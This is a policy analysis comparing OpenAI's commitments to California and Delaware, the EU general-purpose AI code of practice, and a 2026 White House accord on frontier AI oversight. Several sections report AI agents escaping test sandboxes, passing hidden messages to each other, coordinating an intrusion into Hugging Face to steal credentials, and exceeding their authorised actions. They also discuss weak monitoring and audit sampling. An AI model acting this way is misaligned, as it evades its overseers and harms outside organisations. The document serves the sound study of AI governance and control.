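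Anthropic has said it wants a law that lets the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process "grounded in technical facts". Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would include independent third-party evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A law could apply the same terms to every developer, including those that would never volunteer for a review. It would still need an emergency power for findings like Amazon's, with a time limit and a way to appeal.

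## OpenAI's undertakings to the attorneys general of California and Delaware

The attorneys general of California and Delaware used charity law to negotiate with OpenAI before anything had gone wrong, whereas the Commerce Department used export law to restrict Anthropic's models after a problem had appeared. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed that a committee of its nonprofit could halt a model's release even if the model had passed the company's own safety thresholds. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers during a test, before any decision about releasing them.

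### Why two states had a say

The mission of OpenAI's nonprofit, founded in Delaware in 2015, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. A charity's beneficiaries can seldom sue if its directors misuse its assets, so American states give this job to their attorneys general. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", as the Delaware Department of Justice points out. California's attorney general also supervises out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets there, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

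OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and an investment bank. After talks with her and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in spring 2025. In a letter to Bonta that May, OpenAI (2025) maintained that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations. But an objection from either state could have delayed the restructuring in court, so OpenAI had good reason to keep negotiating.

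The attorneys general also used the review to press OpenAI on safety after news reports linked chatbots to suicides. In September 2025, they reminded the board that OpenAI's plan "is subject to review" and urged it to "amplify safety", according to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*. In the memorandum that Bonta's office signed the next month, OpenAI promises to keep reducing risks to teenagers.

The two states obtained 20 concessions. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the new for-profit company and received a stake of about 26%, then worth $130 billion. In its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, the coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring, called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the first plan, though still contrary to the charitable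 mission.

### The power to overrule the thresholds

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, which alone can appoint the for-profit company's directors. The only committee member named in the memorandum is the chair, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning. He may not serve as a director of the for-profit company. The other members are part-time directors of the nonprofit, according to Not For Private Gain.

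Kolter may attend every meeting of the for-profit company's board and its committees. He receives all the information its directors regularly get, and anything else they receive about safety and security. OpenAI also promised a contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Bonta was to receive a copy, but OpenAI has not published the contract.

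The committee's strongest power is to require safeguards or stop a release, even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release", in the Delaware Department of Justice's words. California obtained nearly identical wording. OpenAI sets these thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, a policy that covers abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and AI research. If a new model stayed below every threshold but persuaded lonely users in trials to break off contact with their families, the committee could hold it back without proving that anyone broke a rule.

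This is a residual control right, because the committee decides what the thresholds leave open. The thresholds are a minimum standard, so the committee can require more, but nothing in the clause lets it approve a model that the thresholds would block. The wording also means that passing the agreed tests is not enough to make a model ready for sale, as managers under commercial pressure might otherwise argue.

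The clause is less clear about models still in development. The committee oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", and its approval right should extend to testing, since a model that escapes from a test is a security problem. But the strongest measure in the clause is halting a release, so OpenAI could argue that the committee can require a more secure test environment but cannot end a training run. The September 2024 board resolution that defined the committee's authority might settle this, but OpenAI has not published that either.

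The nonprofit's board can change the committee's powers without Bonta's consent, though it must give him advance notice of any material change. The nonprofit controls the for-profit company only while it holds a special class of shares, which its board may give up. That would probably count as a change of control, so Bonta would get 21 days' notice.

### What the attorneys general can demand

Bonta's rights under the memorandum mostly concern changes to OpenAI's structure. The table shows how much they would help him with a security failure inside the company.

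| Right | When it applies | Use in a security failure |
|---|---|---|
| 21 days' notice | Before the nonprofit consents to one of four corporate changes | None, unless the failure leads to such a change |
| Experts at the nonprofit's expense | When he reviews one of those changes | None, so he would have to pay for his own engineers |
| Meetings with the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee | Twice a year | Some, but this is not the committee that can halt a release |
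| Meetings with the for-profit company's senior staff | Every quarter, and more often as needed | Considerable, if the staff raise the problem |
| A public report on progress towards the mission | At least once a year | Little, because it may come months later |

Delaware's terms largely match California's, judging by Not For Private Gain's comparison of the two documents. One difference is that OpenAI must notify California, but not Delaware, if it plans to move its headquarters out of California.

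The memorandum lists no penalties, but Bonta could ask the San Francisco court to enforce any term OpenAI broke. He also made his consent conditional on OpenAI having withheld no material facts, so he might be able to object later if it had. In May 2026, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked him to revisit the deal because of evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). But by then OpenAI had completed the restructuring and raised another $122 billion, so a judge would have been reluctant to undo it. Bonta's most useful protection was a sentence near the end of the memorandum that reserved all his other legal rights.

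### The breach of Hugging Face

In May 2026, models that OpenAI was training found a way onto the internet from their sandbox, a closed environment for testing. Staff noticed that agents (models working through a task on their own) were leaving messages for agents in other sandboxes, but did not realise how serious this was. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test of hacking ability and advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which erased the agents' message board as a side effect, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents then found another way to communicate.

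That weekend, the agents broke into Hugging Face. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to Not For Private Gain, and they stole internal credentials and copied several private code repositories. Hugging Face's investigators found that the agents had reached only five customer datasets, and believe they were looking for the test's answers, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, by which time Hugging Face had already announced the attack.

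OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented". Bonta called it "entirely foreseeable", according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Both descriptions are partly right. OpenAI used sandboxes because it knew a model might try to reach the internet, and one employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". But hundreds of supposedly separate agents had organised an attack together, and even Hugging Face's chief executive said it felt "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Many unforeseen risks will probably be familiar dangers that appear in a form or on a scale nobody planned for.

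The committee had two obvious opportunities to intervene, on 27 June and before the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI later admitted that it had not used the monitors that read a model's written reasoning on these tests. The committee could have insisted on them, but only if it knew about the problem. Kolter is entitled to the information that the for-profit company's directors receive, so if the responders never told the directors about their advice, he had no right to hear of it. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes, or whether the committee played any part in the decisions. Afterwards, OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation of the breach.

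### The pauses and the shelved release

In August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model, Astra, which seemed likely to reach "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. It paused training and tests of Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios reported that OpenAI also stopped, for two weeks, some of the training that prepares models for release. The largest training run restarted on 28 August, and on 1 September OpenAI formally classified Astra as critical.

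OpenAI had no written safeguards for a model at that level. Its framework left them for a later update, which was supposed to come before any model became critical. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had announced new safeguards but had not yet updated the framework when it classified Astra. Somebody therefore had to decide, without an agreed standard, which precautions were sufficient. The committee's power suits this situation well because the committee could have required better safeguards without stopping the model altogether.

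Another agent escaped during a training run on 20 September. According to IBTimes UK, California alleges that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but that the run continued for two hours before human reviewers intervened. OpenAI then said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to the escape, while the Associated Press linked it to summer incidents in which agents probed American government websites. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

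It matters for the undertakings who at OpenAI made these decisions. Managers who pause training on their own initiative can also resume it themselves, but if the committee requires a pause, they need its agreement to resume. If the committee held back GPT-6.1 Astra, that would be the clearest known use of its power, whereas a decision by managers would be evidence of their caution but not of the committee's influence. Not For Private Gain's review in early September attributes the August pauses to the company without naming who ordered them, and asks OpenAI to disclose when the committee has used its authority.

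In court in May, Kolter described the committee's two known requests to delay a model, so both came before the breach. He also testified that nobody had pushed back. The requests show that the committee can affect a launch date, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the delays cost the company. It is much easier for a company to agree to wait another week for test results than to shelve a finished product.

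A committee of part-time directors can't respond to an escape within two hours, but it could require in advance that any run stop automatically when an agent leaves its sandbox. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of stock exchanges, which halt trading at a level fixed beforehand so that nobody has to decide during a panic. Such a rule doesn't have to describe what the agent might do next, so it works for dangers that nobody has imagined. The committee could then take its time deciding when to let the run continue.

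### Shared directors and scarce information

Nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sat on the for-profit company's board in early September. Kolter was the exception, so every other member of his committee belonged to both boards. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that when the deal was announced, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony has since provided some evidence that it has.

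On safety and security, the for-profit company's directors must also consider only the mission, which makes the overlap less of a legal problem. The overlap may also help the committee, since members who attend the company's board meetings know its plans. In practice, though, a director who has approved a launch schedule at one meeting may find it awkward to vote against the launch at another. Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. The two who joined in July run Nubank and BNY, both OpenAI customers.

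The memorandum deals with this partly through annual training, in which the for-profit company's own compliance officer and outside lawyers teach directors on both boards that their duties are to the mission. A second director who serves only the nonprofit would probably help more. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to appoint one and had not done so by early September, according to Not For Private Gain.

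The coalition also found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help the committee supervise the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the for-profit company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". If the directors see their roles this way, they may be slow to use their powers. Since the nonprofit's board makes the final decision on what staff it reasonably needs, it could assign engineers to the committee over the company's objections, and those engineers could look for problems themselves instead of waiting for the company's managers to report them.

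Another criticism is that OpenAI does not publish the committee's decisions. Outsiders learned of the two requests only because Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop a system is "a claim, not a fact" until somebody has used or tested it. They would also expect a company to name who decides and to give a date and a number that others can check. The committee has a named chair, but OpenAI has not disclosed when the committee made the two requests, which models they concerned or why it made them. Secrecy about a model's weaknesses can be justified, but OpenAI could reveal how long a delay lasted without helping an attacker. The companies that signed the White House accord in September also promised board committees, which will be just as hard for outsiders to judge if their decisions stay secret.

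### California goes to court

Bonta opened a formal investigation of the breach and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. On 16 November, he sued both the for-profit company and the OpenAI Foundation, which is supposed to supervise the company. Jennings does not appear to have taken any public action over the breach, although she said in 2025 that both attorneys general had an "ongoing duty to hold OpenAI accountable".

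In *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law by misleading the public about its safeguards, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning a danger to a considerable number of people. Neither claim is for breach of the memorandum. OpenAI could have kept every promise about where the committee sits and who chairs it and still have let its agents escape. General laws were more useful to Bonta because they apply to the harm itself, whether or not he had foreseen it in 2025.

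The lawsuit also shows that the memorandum's promise of "timely information" had achieved little. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had made only 27 of these incidents public, according to the complaint. Most of the 80 may have been minor, and they were not necessarily successful attacks. Bonta says OpenAI refused to give details and answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. When he accepted the restructuring, he said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) that the concessions he had obtained ensured "safety will be prioritized". He now blames the breach on a culture that puts growth first.

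OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has found. It said it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with Bonta's office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI's objection has some basis, since models from Anthropic and Meta had also entered other organisations' systems. But Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. OpenAI's breach also involved far more coordination between agents than the others did, and the company's staff had seen warning signs for weeks.

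No court has ruled on the allegations. Bonta is seeking a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, plus any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties for both defendants would total only $400,000. The total could be much higher if the court also counted misleading statements separately. An injunction could change OpenAI's conduct more than these penalties would. For instance, the judge could order the company to report every escape to Bonta within a fixed number of days, even if it harmed no one outside OpenAI.

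## The European code of practice for general-purpose AI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California relied on laws about unfair competition and public nuisance. The European Union already had a law for the most advanced models, the AI Act, and a code of practice explaining how developers can comply with it. The code names four risks that developers must always assess and requires them to search for others. Few agreements with frontier developers give as much detail on how to look for unlisted risks.

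### A voluntary code for binding duties

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task) in the EU. Article 53 requires every such company to document its model and have a copyright policy. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which in practice are the most advanced ones. Their developers must test the models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The code explains how companies can meet these duties, which the Act states only briefly.

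Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter sets out ten commitments that expand on Article 55 (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). The Commission, the EU's executive, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

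The main benefit of signing is predictability, because the European Commission promised to focus its enforcement against signatories on whether they adhere to the code. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the code's own text. Fines are for breaking the Act, not the code, so a signatory that departs from the code can still argue that it met its legal duties in another way.

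### Who signed

About 26 companies had signed the code by early August 2025, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed, although Google was worried about the effect of the EU's AI rules on innovation. Outlook Business reported that xAI signed only the safety chapter because it considers the rules on transparency and copyright harmful.

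Meta refused to sign any part of the code. According to Newswav, the company thought it would hold back innovation and said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the European Commission's list of signatories either. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the safety chapter could meaningfully improve safety if enough developers adopt it.

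Meta still has the same duties under the Act, but it has not agreed to any particular method of looking for unlisted risks. If it missed such a risk, the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, would first have to decide what counts as a reasonable search.

### Searching for risks outside the list

The code names four risks that signatories must assess for every model with systemic risk: that the model helps someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, that people lose the ability to direct it or shut it down, that it enables large-scale cyberattacks, and that it manipulates large populations or powerful decision-makers.

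To find others, a developer compiles a list of possible risks under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code's examples include major accidents, public mental health, the concentration of power and animal welfare. The developer must also consider incidents and near misses involving its own and similar models. It then examines the possible sources of each risk, including a model's abilities and its tendencies, such as colluding with other models.

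Only systemic risks stay on the list, meaning those that are specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread through the products that use the model. The Act's definition also refers to "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm, so a danger that no careful developer could have foreseen may enter the process only after it has caused harm.

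The code tries to reduce such surprises by requiring open-ended testing for "unexpected behaviours", but only as part of analysing risks that the developer has already identified. Testers looking into cyberattacks may well notice something unrelated, but nobody has to test for risks the developer hasn't identified.

### An illustration: a bank run by AI agents

In a hypothetical case, a developer is about to release a model that can manage household savings, and several European banks plan to offer it to their customers. One of the developer's researchers worries that if a rumour spread about a bank, thousands of agents would withdraw their customers' money at once. This isn't one of the four named risks, because nobody is attacking or manipulating anyone and the customers can switch their agents off.

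**Identification.** The code mentions economic security as an example, so the developer puts the risk on its first list. The sales team then argues that the risk isn't systemic, because any banking app can move money. The researcher replies that only the newest models can read the news and act on it without help. The code directs signatories to resolve such doubts in good faith, considering how likely and severe the harm is. But the developer makes the decision, and if it sides with the sales team, it doesn't carry out the remaining steps for this risk.

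Suppose the researcher wins. The developer studies past bank runs and gives a false rumour to 10,000 copies of the agent, and 3,000 of them withdraw everything within an hour. If the same share did so at a bank where 200,000 customers use the agent and have €20,000 each, they would withdraw €1.2 billion. The testers also notice that some agents warn others about the rumour, which was not part of the scenario.

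**Acceptance criteria.** For the four named risks, a developer has to define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. For other risks, it may use a different criterion if tiers are unsuitable. In the bank example, the developer decides that no more than 5% of agents should withdraw within an hour. It also needs a safety margin in case the test was too optimistic, so it aims for 3%. But withdrawals by even 5% of agents would take €200 million out of the bank, and a central bank might find that far too much. The code lists expert interviews as a way to gather information but does not oblige the developer to ask a central bank. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, has published an example of the framework in which a developer sets out such criteria, with placeholders for the developer to fill in.

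**Safeguards.** The 30% result is well above the limit, so the developer can't release the model yet. The developer trains the agents to check rumours against official announcements and makes them ask the customer before any large transfer. It then has to repeat the whole process, including the search for risks, because a safeguard can create a new problem. In the second test, 2% of agents withdraw.

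In a report to the AI Office, the developer explains why it considers the risk acceptable and what would change that, for example if twice as many customers used the agent. The report includes the test results and at least five random samples of what the agents did. The AI Office can ask for more samples and question the 5% limit. But the report is due only when the model goes on sale, and the AI Office may let a developer that acts in good faith deliver the full version up to 15 business days later. The release therefore doesn't need the AI Office's approval, and the agents could be managing people's savings before an official has read about the danger.

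### After the release

Signatories must report serious incidents to the AI Office within a fixed time.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

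These deadlines run from the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, which gives more time to a company that monitors its agents badly. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so under this rule it would have had about twelve days from the attack. Near misses have no deadline of their own, although a developer must update its report if a near miss seriously undermines its reasons for thinking the model safe.

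The code also requires signatories to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market, to its written reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. These evaluators can look for dangers that the developer left off its list. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

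A developer can skip this process for a model that is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through it. The new model must score no higher on the relevant benchmarks, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. This exemption saves a lot of repeated work, but it is least reliable for unforeseen risks, because a developer that hasn't thought of a danger will honestly report that it foresees nothing new.

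### The taskforce and the scientific panel

The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help companies apply the code consistently. Its rules of procedure and list of members are public, but little is known about what it has done. The taskforce could considerably influence the code's meaning, because the code defines "best practice" as what developers of the most advanced models accept as best. If the taskforce's members all adopted a weak test for some new danger, that test could become best practice. The AI Office would have grounds to object, because the code often demands the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. As chair, the office would at least hear what the companies were planning.

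The scientific panel is independent of the developers. The Commission appointed its 60 members in June 2026. They serve in a personal capacity for two-year terms that the Commission can renew, with no more than three members from any one country, according to Corriere Comunicazioni's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the vice-chair is Nicolas Moës. Bengio, Samwald and Markus Anderljung, who helped to lead the drafting of the safety chapter, are also members. They know the intent behind the chapter but may find it harder to see its gaps.

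Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The risk doesn't have to be on an existing list. The panel can't on its own question a developer or test a model, but it can ask the Commission to request information. An alert can lead the Commission to evaluate the model, though the Commission may also decide to do nothing. No alert seems to have become public.

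The panel can influence developers without issuing an alert, because signatories must consider its warnings when they compile their lists of risks. If it published a paper on bank runs, the sales team in the illustration would find the idea much harder to dismiss. The panel met on 9 October to discuss the summer's escapes, and the AI Office followed the panel's advice in sending questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

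### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the Commission's new powers, which apply to both signatories and non-signatories.

| Article | Power | Possible use in the bank-run case |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Ask how the developer arrived at 5% |
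| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | Repeat the test with other rumours |
| 93 | Order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Stop the agents from making transfers until the safeguards improve |
| 101 | Fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fine a company with a turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million for concealing the first test |

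Before it issues an order under Article 93, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue with the company. The company can offer commitments, and the Commission can then make them binding. The two sides can therefore agree on terms for a danger after it appears, when they know much more about it. Anthropic and the American government did something similar over Fable 5, but the government had shut the model down first and kept the power to do so again without stating any criteria.

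The AI Office used its powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some developers of the most advanced models received requests about security, external testing and the monitoring of models after release. More than 30 companies received a separate set about copyright and training data.

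Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding. A reluctant company might dispute this because they were titled "Simple request for information", and another part of the Act lets a company leave a simple request unanswered, as long as any answer it does give is accurate. That argument would probably fail, because Article 91 contains no such exception for models.

In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report after its agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. A Commission spokesman would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed it on time. On 11 September, he warned developers that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". By then the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

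OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the summer's incidents. The Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). In early November it asked both companies more questions, including how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had been filing reports but the Commission still had no overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and Virkkunen thought the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing.

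The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk. Its general power to ask questions let it do this without first amending the Act or the code. The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

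Those proceedings would have to settle whether the Act covers testing. It exempts research before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this exemption covers the escapes. A Commission official told journalists that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act does apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. On that reading, a developer's duties would begin only when a model escapes, too late to prevent the escape with a more secure test environment.

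Bloomberg's sources suggested a broader reading, in which the incidents count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The code supports this reading, because its signatories recognise that they should assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, so they would look inconsistent if they argued the opposite. But the code can't extend the Act, and a court may have to decide which reading is correct.

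The Commission has reason to be cautious. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". If officials expect a trade dispute to harm Europe more than a fine would help, they may settle for asking questions. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had called for early use of the powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years".

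### Too vague or too detailed

Most of the code's commitments contain words like "appropriate", which critics can cite as vague. In an open letter, which Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups object that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They call on the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, such as those about test results. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) left out performance indicators and strengthened the reporting commitments instead.

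The best reply is that the reports make developers turn a vague standard into a precise rule. In the illustration, the code never mentions 5%, but once the developer has written down that figure, the AI Office can check whether the developer kept to it. This works even for a danger that the drafters never imagined, because the developer writes the rule when it knows what the danger is. The code also calls for its terms to be interpreted in light of their purpose, which makes loopholes harder to exploit. The weakness is that the AI Office needs enough engineers to recognise a bad figure, and the threat of a fine for misleading answers is not much use if those answers go undetected.

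The opposite complaint is that so much detail will soon be out of date. The code's definition of the outside attackers that developers should guard against already looks vulnerable to this. It describes them as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over a weekend, so an attacker who controlled similar agents might need far less time, money and help. A developer that protected its models only against the attackers in the definition could satisfy the wording of the code and still have models that are easy to steal.

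Most of the detail should last longer, because it concerns reports and deadlines, which don't depend on what models can do. Developers have to review their own frameworks at least once a year, and sooner if an incident gives them reason to doubt their methods. The code's lists are open-ended, and a developer may use a different method if it works at least as well. The definition of attackers is also a minimum, since developers must consider their models' expected abilities when they decide whom to guard against.

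Vagueness is therefore the bigger problem. A developer that sets a loose limit and keeps to it will comply unless the AI Office is willing to tell it the limit is wrong. There is no public case of the AI Office doing that so far.

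## The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with executives from six companies: Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), Nvidia (Jensen Huang), OpenAI (Greg Brockman) and xAI (Elon Musk) (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Microsoft, which lets CAISI test its models, did not sign. The accord is one page long, or two with the signatures, while the safety chapter of the European code contains ten detailed commitments.

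The accord covers the models that these companies are training and selling now. Its title is misleading because "super intelligence" usually means a machine far cleverer than any person. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence".

### Four layers

Under the accord's first layer, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its developers intend) during training and deployment. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also calls on companies to stop their models from breaking into computer systems or entering them in unintended ways, as models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all recently done.

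The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works and whether the company fixes the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then checks the monitoring again. An independent board committee receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them.

The committee could be useful if executives ignore their own staff, because under the accord, internal safety warnings should also reach directors who don't manage the launch schedule. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI's executives had dismissed such warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

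The first layer covers more unforeseen risks than it appears to. A model that lied to its operators would be badly aligned, so the company should be watching for this even though the accord does not list deception. The clause on unintended access also clearly covers a model that causes harm by itself, while Anthropic's promises after the Fable 5 dispute do not clearly cover that case.

But each company decides almost everything else. The accord sets no threshold at which a capability becomes too dangerous, and it doesn't provide for a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard points out. It doesn't appear to define "independent" either, so a company could argue that a director with business ties to it counts as independent.

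The auditor's task is also limited to checking whether controls operate as the company intended. Suppose a company tests a million agents, and 100 of them try to break into a system they should leave alone. The company's policy is for staff to read a random 1% of the transcripts. Even if the staff recognise every bad transcript they read, there is a 37% chance that they read none of the 100 (0.99¹⁰⁰). An auditor could still confirm that they had read their 1% and truthfully report that the control was working as intended.

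Accountants who audit a company's financial controls check separately whether the controls are well designed and whether they work in practice. An AI auditor would have to insist on examining both, but the accord doesn't clearly give it the right to do so.

### The case for a short text

A one-page text is quick to negotiate, and the six companies signed the accord two months after Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other companies' systems. Congress was still considering the FRONTIER Act in October.

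The accord's brevity also makes it easier to adapt. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that detailed technical rules could quickly become obsolete. An auditor can change the tests from one model to the next without asking six companies and the White House to amend the accord.

The best argument for the accord is that rivals agreed to it. A developer that pays for outside audits and waits for the results may lose customers to one that does neither, but if all six do it, none falls behind the others. The signatories disagreed about much else, and Amodei had just called for the industry to slow down. They could probably all sign because the accord leaves open whether to do so, and a more precise text might have had fewer signatures.

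In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a Cato Institute commentary, Londoño (2026) considered the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, seemed to think the work was done and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

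The accord includes a vague sentence about turning the commitments into law "over time". Experience with audits could help Congress write a better law, but the accord also lets opponents of a law argue that the industry is already dealing with the problem. The precedent is discouraging. Crowell & Moring recall that President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in July and September 2023. Three years later, the models were much more powerful and the main federal response was another voluntary commitment.

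### What happens if a company breaks it

The accord has no penalties, no agency in charge of compliance and no government certification, according to National Law Review. Trump compared it to a constitution, though courts normally enforce constitutions.

A public promise can still have legal consequences. California is suing OpenAI partly for allegedly misleading people about its safeguards. A company that falsely told its customers it had hired an outside auditor could face a similar claim from a state attorney general. The accord's broad wording makes most such claims difficult, however, because it is much harder to prove that a company's controls are not "robust" than that its auditor does not exist.

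The lack of a common standard also makes audit reports hard to compare. If Google's auditor tests whether agents can escape from a sandbox and Meta's only reads the company's written procedures, two favourable reports mean very different things. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which could gradually solve this.

Competitors who set standards together risk violating antitrust law. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. An agreement on how to test models is probably fairly safe legally, but one on when to withhold a model looks much more like rivals restricting supply. The rule on withholding models would also matter most if a new danger appeared. A statute could resolve this by authorising companies to agree on safety delays.

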